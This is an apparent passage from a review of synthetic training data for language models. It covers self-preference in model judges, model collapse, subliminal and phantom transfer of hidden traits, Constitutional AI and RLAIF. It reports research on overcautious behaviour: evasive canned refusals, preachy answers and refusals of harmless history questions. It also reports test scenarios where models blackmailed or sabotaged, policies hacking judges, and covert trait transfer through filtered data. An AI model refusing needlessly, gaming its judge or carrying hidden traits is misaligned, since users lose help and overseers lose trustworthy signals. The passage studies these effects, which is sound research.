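|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.33 | 75.1 | 4.95 | 0.258 |
| Llama 8B alone | 11.04 | 73.1 | 4.92 | 0.193 |
| Four small models | 6.88 | 75.5 | 4.93 | 0.159 |
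| People | 4.34 | 76.6 | 2.79 | −0.013 |

Training on synthetic answers from a single source made Llama 8B worse at predicting human text and made its own answers less varied. After training on four sources, it predicted human text better than before training, and its lexical diversity stayed about the same. Training on human answers from Dolly improved both measures more, but the human test answers also came from Dolly, which gave that model an advantage.

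Llama 70B showed a similar pattern. Its perplexity on human text was 5.94 before training, 5.86 after training on data from one medium-sized model, 4.42 after training on data from several, and 3.68 after training on human data. In samples of 100 answers from each version of Llama 70B, wording varied about as much after training on data from four large models (61.7) as after training on human data (61.5), compared with 58.4 before training. Differences in semantic diversity were not significant for either model.

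Variety among the sources may not have produced this benefit. The single source was always a Llama model, and for Llama 8B it was the same model that Schaffelder and Gatt then trained. No dataset came entirely from another developer's model, such as Qwen, so perhaps answers from any such model would have helped as much as a mixture. Schaffelder and Gatt say they cannot separate the effect of source diversity from the other effects of mixing unlike models.

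Answer quality tended to be higher after training on synthetic data than on human data, mainly because human data lowered it. Llama 70B scored 4.80 before training, between 4.79 and 4.87 after training on any of the synthetic datasets, and 3.91 after training on human answers. These scores cover only answers to harmful requests, so they are weak evidence about everyday use. The grader, Llama 3.1 70B, also had a strong bias against human writing in another part of the study. Still, some of the decline was real. For example, one answer from the 8B model trained on human data was a list of 52 nearly identical items.

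The starting point probably matters because Meta had already trained these models on a great deal of carefully prepared data, and three passes through Dolly's short answers could easily undo some of that training. A base model has no such training to undo. The result therefore shows only that Dolly was a poor addition to a finished assistant, not that human demonstrations are worse for the first stage of InstructGPT.

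Further training also made most of the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, whoever had written the answers.

### Models as judges of their own writing

Schaffelder and Gatt also tested the fine-tuned models as judges, to see how strongly they favoured Llama's writing over others'. The source models summarised 100 news articles, and the judges chose between pairs of summaries, including ones by people. The judges saw each pair in both orders to cancel out position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears.

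The self-preference score is the average rate at which a judge chose Llama's summaries minus the rate for the other models' summaries. Before further training, Llama 8B chose its own about 80% of the time and the other models' about 55%. All the training data reduced this bias. Human data reduced it most, and data from several sources reduced it more than data from one.

Llama 8B's result with human data looks better than it is. After training on that data, the judge chose every writer's summaries about half the time, as it would by chance, so it may have lost its ability to tell summaries apart along with its bias. Llama 70B is better evidence that human data reduces self-preference. Its self-preference fell from 0.238 to 0.060, but the model still had clear preferences among the writers, choosing Qwen's summaries 68% of the time and Command R+'s 43%.

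Even in that test, the summaries counted as the judge's own came from the original Llama. A model trained on human answers no longer writes like the original, so a weaker preference for the original's summaries does not prove that the trained model would judge its own new summaries fairly. The effect also depended on the rating format. When the judges rated summaries one at a time from 1 to 5, the untrained Llama 70B gave its own only 0.02 points more than the other models'.

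The bias against human writing was harder to remove. Llama 70B almost never chose a human summary before training, and did so only 10% of the time after training on human data. Some of the human summaries may have been worse, which the experiment cannot rule out because no person judged them.

### Model collapse

The narrowing after single-source training took one round, and further rounds can make it much worse. Model collapse is the decline of models over several generations when each learns from the output of the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes early collapse, in which rare content disappears, from late collapse, in which the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

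Chance alone can cause the early losses. Suppose a phrase occurs in one answer out of 1,000, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 answers to train its successor. The probability that none of them contains the phrase is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. If none does, the successor cannot learn the phrase from those answers, and neither can any later generation. Imperfect training and each model's limited capacity add further errors.

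Shumailov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model wrote continuations of all the passages, and each later model was trained only on the previous model's continuations. Later models produced more of the kind of text to which the first model assigned the highest probability, but also some text that it would never have produced. Their perplexity on real text rose and then levelled off. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put the final level in an earlier version of the experiment at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training, performance declined only slightly.

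The severe results come from discarding the old data after every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping everything and adding each generation's output to it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Errors on held-out stories rose with each generation when new data replaced old, and stayed level or fell when data accumulated. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment were themselves synthetic.)

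A simplified mathematical model shows why. In linear regression, each round of replacement adds the same amount of error, so after $n$ rounds the total is $n$ times that of the first. If data accumulate, the new output is a shrinking part of the whole, and round $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much as the first. The total can never exceed

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

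times the first round's error. Larger amounts of purely synthetic data are not enough. If the dataset grows at the same rate but the original data disappear, round $i$ adds $1/i$, and that sum grows without limit, although slowly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same in their language models, which still declined under this arrangement but at a lower rate.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. But they compare the mixture with an all-real dataset of the same size, so each synthetic example replaces a real one, and they count a lasting disadvantage as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for errors that keep growing. The two results are compatible because a model can be stable over many generations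 and still be worse than one trained on real data alone.

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They consider a catastrophic decline unlikely if synthetic data is added to the real data, but they expect some rare content to disappear and don't know how much. In image experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, keeping the real data and adding synthetic data preserved the main differences between generated faces but lost details such as glasses. An average error score can easily miss such a loss.

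In fine-tuning, Lambert associates collapse mostly with models that train on their own unfiltered, repetitive output. Adding human data, using several teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality largely avoid it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise lists accumulating real data and keeping its share high enough among the remedies. Mixing in real data keeps rare content available to each new model. Filtering removes errors before the next model can copy them, but the filter needs information that the generating model lacked, such as the correct result of a calculation. A filter that kept only the most typical answers would make the data even less varied.

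Replacing InstructGPT's demonstrations takes only one round of generation, which is far from the conditions that produce late collapse. The more likely loss is variety in wording, as in the Dolly experiment. Using several teachers may reduce this loss.

### Subliminal learning

Filters can only remove what they detect, and in 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can acquire its teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning.

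In the basic experiment, researchers give the teacher an instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. Then they fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student often names the owl. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning.

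Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student. They instructed the teacher to love cats and had it generate 25,800 lists of numbers. A student trained on these lists using LoRA at rank 1, the lowest possible rank, named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. When the researchers instead trained all of the student's parameters on the same lists, it named the cat only 3% of the time.

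The transfer is much stronger when teacher and student start from the same model. The papers call this a shared base model, although here it had already been through alignment training. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama students on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen students named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the LoRA setting, and the Llama students did so in a few percent. Llama had not named it once in 1,000 answers before training, so transfer does not require a shared starting model.

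Blank and colleagues explain this through the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. An instruction to love cats shifts these numbers in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the digits the teacher writes. A student built from the same model can reproduce those digits by learning a similar shift, which also gives it the preference for cats. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Another model represents cats differently, so a change that helps it predict the digits need not affect its favourite animal.

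It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect vanished when they trained all the parameters, and that it depended heavily on context. They trained one student with a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals under that same prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

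Feng and colleagues refute the claim in that title. They found that training all the parameters on 500,000 different lists also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 lists up to forty times did not have the same effect. Larger synthetic datasets may therefore carry more hidden influence. However, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each setting. When they instead chose the one that gave the best predictions of unseen number lists, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred. Ordinary training may therefore produce much less transfer than their highest figures.

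A variant called phantom transfer comes closer to InstructGPT's demonstrations. A teacher with a hidden preference, for example for Catholicism, answers Alpaca's prompts. Rules and a model judge remove answers that reveal the preference, but students still acquire it, even students from another model family. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the remaining answers contained a clue, such as the word "grace" or "reverence". When they used a newer judge to filter a fresh set of answers, students trained with rank-1 LoRA named Catholicism about half as often. Better filters therefore help when the influence lies in the wording, but number lists contain no such wording to filter.

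Useful abilities can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a teacher model had learned to count letters and then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions. Without seeing any counting questions, students trained on those answers counted letters better than students trained on the original model's answers.

A model can even pass on a preference without writing any of the training data. In logit-linear selection, a model instructed to love owls scores the pairs in an existing preference dataset. A pair scores highly if the instruction raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO on the highest-scoring pairs can then give a student model the preference for owls. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, raising $\beta$, which holds the student closer to its reference model, strengthened this transfer. A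 dataset of human-written answers can therefore still carry a model's influence if a model chose which comparisons to keep.

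## Constitutional AI and the replacement of harmlessness labels by written principles

Most of the projects described so far had models write prompts or demonstrations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replaced preference labels as well. According to Lambert, its method is the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF.

Anthropic had already trained an assistant on separate human preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers for the first set, and for the second they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and labelled the results. The resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving canned refusals for the rest of the conversation. The crowdworkers had rewarded such evasive answers.

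In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept the helpfulness labels but replaced the harmlessness labels with a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. A model applied the principles, first to write demonstrations and then to compare answers. They called the second step reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

### Critique and revision

The process starts with a model that Anthropic trained with RLHF on helpfulness labels alone. It follows instructions well, including harmful ones. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack.

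The researchers then ask the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the answer. The model writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. When asked to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the model advises against the break-in and warns of legal trouble.

Each principle consists of a request for a critique and a matching request for a revision. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and drew one at random for each of four rounds per prompt. They then fine-tuned a base model on the prompts paired with the revisions. They also included the starting model's answers to ordinary prompts to preserve helpfulness. This process is the same as InstructGPT's first stage, except that a model writes all the demonstrations.

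The first revision usually removed most of the harm, even though the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Skipping the critique made little difference to harmlessness scores for the largest model, with 52 billion parameters. Smaller models benefited more from the critique.

Random selection of principles could also produce odd critiques. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, the first revision rejected theft and suggested food banks. The fourth critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, though nothing in the question suggested the user was a child. One of the 16 principles concerns suitability for children and was presumably the one drawn.

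### Labels from a principle

For the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Suppose that, for the wifi question, answer A is "I can't help with that", while answer B explains the privacy problem and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. (These answers and the probabilities below are invented.)

A feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and a principle drawn from another set of 16. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The text ends with "The answer is:", and the researchers record the model's probabilities of continuing with A and with B. If the probabilities are 0.12 for A and 0.48 for B, the label for B is $0.48/(0.12+0.48) = 0.8$.

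InstructGPT's labels recorded only which answer won. A label that is a probability $p$ changes the reward-model loss for the pair to

$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-d)$$

where $d$ is B's score minus A's. The loss is smallest when $\sigma(d) = p$, that is, when $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For $p = 0.8$ this is about 1.39. With a hard label of 1, there is no best value, because every further increase in $d$ lowers the loss. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones. They suspect that this is because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it favoured with 80% probability were better about 80% of the time.

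The rest follows InstructGPT, except that the reward model learns from a mixture of these labels and the human ones for helpfulness.

### Chain-of-thought labels and clamping

The feedback model was normally a base model given a few worked examples. It had no preference training, so its judgements of harm came from pretraining, the examples and the principle. In a variant, the helpful RLHF model replaced the base model and reasoned step by step before choosing a response.

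The researchers tested both approaches on 438 pairs of answers that they had written to differ in helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. Reasoning made the larger models significantly more accurate, bringing them close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

But reasoning pushed the soft labels close to 0% or 100%. Once the model has written that B is better, it assigns B a probability near 100%, even if the two answers were almost equally good. Policies trained on such labels learned to give more extreme answers. Clamping the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped only slightly, so Bai and colleagues clamped them to between 40% and 60%, which turned 99% into 60%. In the loss above, that lowers the best score difference for the pair from 4.6 to 0.41, so the policy gains much less by exaggerating features of the preferred answers.

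Clamping turns labels of 0.7 and 0.99 both into 0.6, so the reward model can no longer distinguish a close decision from an easy one. Sampling several chains of reasoning for each pair and averaging the choices would have preserved that distinction, but it takes several times as much computation.

### The human input that remained

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for fine-tuning | 42,496 from people, 140,335 from a model | 135,296 from crowdworkers |
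| Answers for fine-tuning | Model's revisions, 4 per prompt | Helpful RLHF model, 2 per prompt |
| Preference labels | 182,831 from a model | 135,296 from crowdworkers |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | 491,142 from a model | 474,300 from a model |

A model supplied 57% of the preference labels. Bai and colleagues' description of the principles as the only human oversight applies only to harmlessness. Human helpfulness labels influenced both the model that wrote the critiques and revisions and the final reward model.

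People also wrote the principles and the worked examples. Crowdworkers trying to provoke the model wrote realistic harmful prompts, which also served as examples when a model wrote more. The researchers chose the principles by trial and error and rewrote some after seeing how trained models behaved, so they were still giving human feedback, but on rules rather than on thousands of separate answers.

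### What the crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers conversed with two models at a time and chose the better answer to each message. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models. Bai and colleagues converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players and in which only the differences between scores matter.

After the first stage alone, the constitutional model was more harmless than the RLHF model trained only for helpfulness, but less harmless than the RLHF model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than either. After the second stage, it was significantly more harmless than both RLHF models, and less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. It also almost never gave evasive answers. Using chain-of-thought labels made it slightly more harmless and slightly less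 helpful.

The comparison was not quite fair to the human labels. Anthropic collected them when it was asking crowdworkers only about harm, and many had favoured evasive answers. But in the final test, it told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The crowdworkers also came from different platforms in the two periods.

So the result shows that principles could beat outdated human labels, but not that they would beat new labels collected under the new instructions. Still, the method has the advantage of being easy to update. Anthropic could change a principle and have a model relabel everything, whereas new instructions for crowdworkers would have meant paying for the labeling again.

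Another measure of harmfulness used a model trained to predict earlier ratings of how far crowdworkers had succeeded in getting a model to say something harmful. This model scored answers to 64 hostile prompts. On this measure, the constitutional model and the model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness became less harmful during training, while the helpful-only model became more harmful.

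### Preachy answers

When trained too much, the constitutional models became overoptimised. Some became overly harsh, and some added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. When a user asked whether white people were superior to other races, one such model rejected the idea and then assured the user that they were "valued and worthy". In another sample, a user asked whether Asians could be trusted, and the model condemned the stereotype and then suggested therapy.

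Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers. They also made the reward model more robust by drawing from all 16 principles instead of using the same one for every label.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisier but less biased than synthetic preference data. Crowdworkers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If a feedback model slightly favours reassuring phrases, that preference can affect every label, and reinforcement learning then amplifies it.

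### A replication with a smaller model

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the process with Llama 3-8B, using DPO instead of PPO. Zhang used no human helpfulness labels. GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's prompts first taught the model to follow instructions, and GPT-4o later supplied the preference labels. The human work that went into aligning GPT-4 and GPT-4o thus replaced Anthropic's helpfulness labels.

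After the model was trained on about 10,000 revised answers and 5,000 comparisons, the share of hostile prompts that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10, mostly because its second-turn score fell from 5.28 to 4.28.

The final model also tended to repeat polite closing sentences over and over. Zhang traced this to revisions that contained strings of emojis, and concluded that self-improvement of this kind emerges only in larger models. An experiment with one model size can't establish that, and cleaning the revisions might have solved the problem. The lower MT-Bench score may have another cause, since Zhang trained only on harmful prompts after the initial fine-tuning, while Bai and colleagues mixed helpfulness data into both stages.

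One of Zhang's examples shows how such training can teach a model to avoid answering a question. A user asked which bank robbers had been the most effective at getting away with it, and the model listed historical figures such as John Dillinger. The revision replaced the list with remarks about the severity of crime. In the later comparison, one answer called robbery a serious crime, and the other declined because the question would supposedly take "an immense amount of research". GPT-4o had to choose the less harmful answer in terms of toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, and it chose the refusal. Neither answer gave the user any history, and the principle did not penalise this.

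### Why helpfulness may be harder to write down

Written principles suit harmlessness because a judge can often recognise a racist remark or instructions for a crime from the answer alone, and the same rule covers thousands of prompts. When Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles used for revision, harmlessness scores hardly changed. Google's later RLAIF study, discussed in the next section, found that model labels worked better than human ones for harmlessness.

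Helpfulness depends more on the particular request than harmlessness does. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who asks for a word meaning "happy" may want several options, while someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. A judge following a general principle to consider what the user wants still has to work out what that is, and often has to know whether the answer is correct.

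The 2022 experiment did not test this argument about difficulty. Bai and colleagues never tried to replace the helpfulness labels, although they expected that extensive prompting could make a base model helpful without them. Researchers have since made criteria more specific by writing a separate checklist, or rubric, for each prompt.

Harmlessness also cannot always be reduced to simple rules. Askell and colleagues think clear rules work best where errors would be very serious or where people might try to manipulate the model, and they generally prefer judgement elsewhere. They warn that a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this does not serve the user, might learn to prioritise protecting itself over helping. Harmlessness labels are therefore easiest to replace in clear cases, and the success of Constitutional AI does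 not show that a model can replace every kind of preference label.

### Anthropic's constitution as a source of training data today

Anthropic has since replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that explains its reasons and covers helpfulness as well as harm. When Anthropic announced the document in January 2026, it listed the kinds of synthetic data that Claude produces from the document: texts that teach the constitution, conversations where it might apply, answers in line with its values, and rankings of answers.

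*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes one dataset in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude drafts the question and an answer, then rewrites the answer using the relevant section of the constitution. The researchers tested the resulting models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The models did so about 1% of the time, compared with 19% without the final rewrite. Anthropic also uses the constitution earlier in training, before the model sees any demonstrations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) reports that training a model at that stage on synthetic documents about its intended values can change which values it learns from identical fine-tuning later.

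People still supply some of the labels. According to the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still hires crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

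## Model labels against human labels in Google's RLAIF study

Anthropic's experiment didn't settle whether a model's preference labels are as good as people's, because it changed the demonstrations as well as the labels, and its human labels were collected when crowdworkers had different instructions. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) changed only the labeller. They had a language model compare pairs of answers that people had already compared. They then trained one policy with the human labels and another with the model's, and asked people which policy's answers were better.

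Google's study covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The summarisation pairs came from OpenAI's earlier project (92,000 comparisons) and the dialogue pairs from Anthropic's human preference data (more than 40,000 training examples per task). For summarisation, the policy learned during SFT from human-written summaries of about 123,000 Reddit posts. For dialogue, it started as an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time.

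The policy was the smallest version of PaLM 2, called XS, and the labeller was usually the large version, L. The labeller had received instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning, whereas Alpaca's teacher had been trained with RLHF.

### From a prompt to a label

The labelling prompt opens with instructions, sometimes adds worked examples, and then gives the post and two candidate summaries. It ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the natural next token is 1 or 2. The researchers turned the probabilities of these two tokens into a soft label, as Bai and colleagues had done with A and B.

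To counter position bias, Lee and colleagues queried the labeller twice for each pair, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. In a hypothetical example, if summary A gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its final label is 0.6. A labeller that always chose the first position with certainty would give A 1 and then 0, which averages to 0.5, so the final label would show no preference instead of a wrong one.

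Smaller PaLM 2 models more often chose the same position after the two summaries were swapped. This happened for 18% of the pairs with L, 21% with S and 56% with XS. In these cases, L nearly always chose the first summary, and the two smaller models the second.

The labeller could also first write an explanation of which summary was better. The researchers added this explanation to the prompt before reading the two probabilities. The table shows the percentage of the resulting labels that matched human labels.

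| Prompt for PaLM 2 L | Summarisation | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Short instructions and reasoning | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Short instructions and two examples | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed instructions and reasoning | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |

Reasoning slightly raised agreement with human labels in most cases. Worked examples raised it only for harmlessness, and eight of them lowered agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Agreement fell to between 72.8% and 76.2% when Lee and colleagues averaged the verdicts from 16 sampled chains of reasoning per pair, a possible remedy for the overconfident labels in Constitutional AI. Agreement was lower when the sampling was more random.

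The labeller's size mattered more than the prompt. On summaries, agreement was 78.0% for L, 73.8% for S and 62.7% for XS.

Stiennon and colleagues had reported 73% to 77% agreement between people on this data. The model's 78% is slightly higher, but Lee and colleagues measured it only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, and these may be easier. They also used human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task to find the best prompt, so the model-labelled arm still needed some human preference data, though only to choose the wording.

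### What people preferred

The study trained a separate reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a policy with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. Human evaluators ranked the policies' answers to each prompt, with three evaluators per prompt. The right-hand column of each pair estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

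| Comparison | Summarisation, % | Adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue, % | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71 | 59 | 63 | 61 |
| RLHF against SFT | 73 | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50 | 47 | 52 | 50 |

None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. The length adjustment uses a logistic regression that predicts the evaluators' choice from the ratio of the two lengths. In summarisation, both trained policies wrote about 160 characters on average, compared with 132 for the SFT model, and the adjustment removed more than half of their advantage over it. The reduction was similar for both policies, so length does not explain why model labels did as well as human ones.

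For harmless dialogue, evaluators marked each answer on its own as harmful or harmless. The harmless rate was 88% for RLAIF, 76% for RLHF and 64% for the SFT model (91%, 78% and 64% after adjusting for length). This time RLAIF's advantage was significant. The harmless rate doesn't measure usefulness, because a bare refusal counts as harmless.

The reward models' accuracy had suggested a different outcome. In every task, those trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices more accurately than those trained on model labels, with accuracies of 79.3% against 74.2% in summarisation and 76.0% against 67.8% in helpful dialogue. Lee and colleagues point out that the held-out labels came from the same source as the human training labels. The human-trained reward model may therefore have learned some habits of those annotators that the later evaluators did not share.

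A small test of two labelling prompts supports the same conclusion. Labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning agreed with human labels slightly more often than labels from the short prompt (78.0% against 76.1%), and evaluators preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time. But its reward model was less accurate on held-out pairs (74.2% against 77.9%). A reward model's accuracy on such pairs therefore appears to be a poor guide to the quality of the policy it will produce.

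Training a reward model on model and human labels together brought no gain. The resulting policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone.

### A small labeller, and scores without a reward model

In the main experiment, a large model labelled data for a small one, so the policy might have gained from the larger model's knowledge. Lee and colleagues repeated the summarisation task using XS, a model the same size as the policy, as the labeller. The new policy beat the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the large labeller. After adjusting for length, both figures were 59%. XS was a good enough labeller even though it agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, probably because many of its errors were unsystematic and cancelled out over tens of thousands of pairs.

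They also tried leaving out the reward model, a method they call direct RLAIF. During reinforcement learning, the labeller reads each new answer and rates it from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

If the labeller gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1. The researchers then rescale the score to lie between −1 and 1.

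With XS as labeller, direct RLAIF beat the SFT summariser 74% of the time (65% after adjusting for length). It also beat the policy trained through a reward model on the same labeller's preferences, by 60% to 40%. Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons: the reward model copies the labeller imperfectly, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers move away from the SFT-style answers the reward model learned from. In helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF won 66% of the time. There the labeller and the starting policy were the same model, so the model improved by grading its own answers.

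Later experiments found a weakness in this method. A policy that trains against a fixed judge for long enough can learn to exploit the judge's errors. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school maths problems. The reward was a judge's opinion of whether the answer was correct, formed without seeing the right answer. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of answers it accepted from a 0.5-billion-parameter policy rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were actually correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%. The larger judge still made errors, such as accepting a neatly written solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

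Lee and colleagues used a KL penalty, which may have protected their policies, while Wang used none. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for tasks without checkable answers. As policies trained on ordinary model judges, their scores from the training judge kept rising, but their scores from a stronger judge eventually fell.

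### Equal win rates and different answers

A win rate of 50% can mean that two policies write nearly the same answers, or that each is better half of the time for different reasons. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, many were similar, but some differed consistently. The RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age of 20 for an author who had not mentioned one. The RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question that was not in the post, such as "How do I get over this?" It could also get facts wrong. One of its summaries gave 7,000kr as the price of a teenager's computer, when the teenager had paid 5,000kr for the computer and about 2,000kr for a monitor. In a blind rating of 70 examples, the two policies did not differ significantly in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but a sample that small would detect only large differences.

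A win rate also doesn't show whether either answer is good enough. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese company Tencent, measured this separately in *HRLAIF*. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on cleaned answers from GPT models, then trained it with PPO on preference labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each of 18,500 prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo compared nine answers in pairs. The researchers gave it each pair in both orders and had it reason before scoring.

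About 20 annotators evaluated the models' answers to 240 Chinese prompts in 12 categories, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They chose the better of two answers and marked each one as satisfactory or not. A satisfactory answer had to be honest, harmless and helpful.

| Model | Win rate against the SFT model, % | Satisfactory answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 62.9 |
| RLAIF, early in training | 51.5 | 62.5 |
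| RLAIF, middle | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| RLAIF, late | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| HRLAIF | 56.9 | 65.0 |

By the middle of training, people preferred the RLAIF model's answers but found fewer of them acceptable. Li and colleagues found that its wins came mostly from longer, more detailed versions of answers that were already satisfactory. Asked for the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, both models correctly said $28.75, and the RLAIF model won by also showing the calculation. But added detail could also spoil a correct answer. When a user asked for the next line of a classical poem, the SFT model supplied it, and the RLAIF model added a long commentary that misdescribed the poem.

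When people checked samples of GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels, they found that 78% were right for open questions, but only 56% for maths and 48% for multiple-choice questions. Guessing would give 50%. The model's labels favoured detail and style because it often failed to identify the correct answer.

The remedy, hybrid RLAIF, changes the labelling of maths and multiple-choice questions. The labeller first compares each answer's final result with a known solution. A correct answer ranks above a wrong one, and two wrong answers count as a tie. The labeller judges the reasoning only when both answers are correct. Label accuracy rose to 80% for maths and 82% for multiple choice. To improve harmlessness, the researchers also collected 1,000 prompts to which the SFT model had given harmful answers, and had the model write harmless versions to use as the preferred answers.

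Training with the hybrid labels raised the share of satisfactory answers to 65.0%, but that is only five more of the 240 prompts than the SFT model, a difference that could be chance. Basic RLAIF lowered the count by 11. Standard tests of knowledge, maths and coding support the finding better. The average score on four of them fell from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 steps of basic RLAIF and stayed at 47.3 with the hybrid labels. PPO was the same in both cases, so the labels were the likely cause. With longer training, though, the hybrid version declined too.

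Li and colleagues did not train a policy on human labels, so they cannot show that human labels would have avoided the problem. Hurried contractors may also reward style over correctness. The remedy reintroduces outside information, because someone has to supply the known solutions.

Model judges have since become much better at recognising correct answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively right. GPT-4o, from 2024, chose correctly 67% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, did so 96% of the time. Agreement with human preferences in conversation hardly changed. On MT-Bench, every judge, old or new, agreed with human experts between 79% and 85% of the time. People disagree with each other on such pairs, so there may be little room left to improve.

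### How far the biases of judges persist

Position bias has nearly vanished in some tests of newer model judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured how many more verdicts changed when the order of the answers was swapped than when the same prompt was repeated. The difference was 37 and 21 in 100 verdicts for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 in 100 for five judges from 2026.

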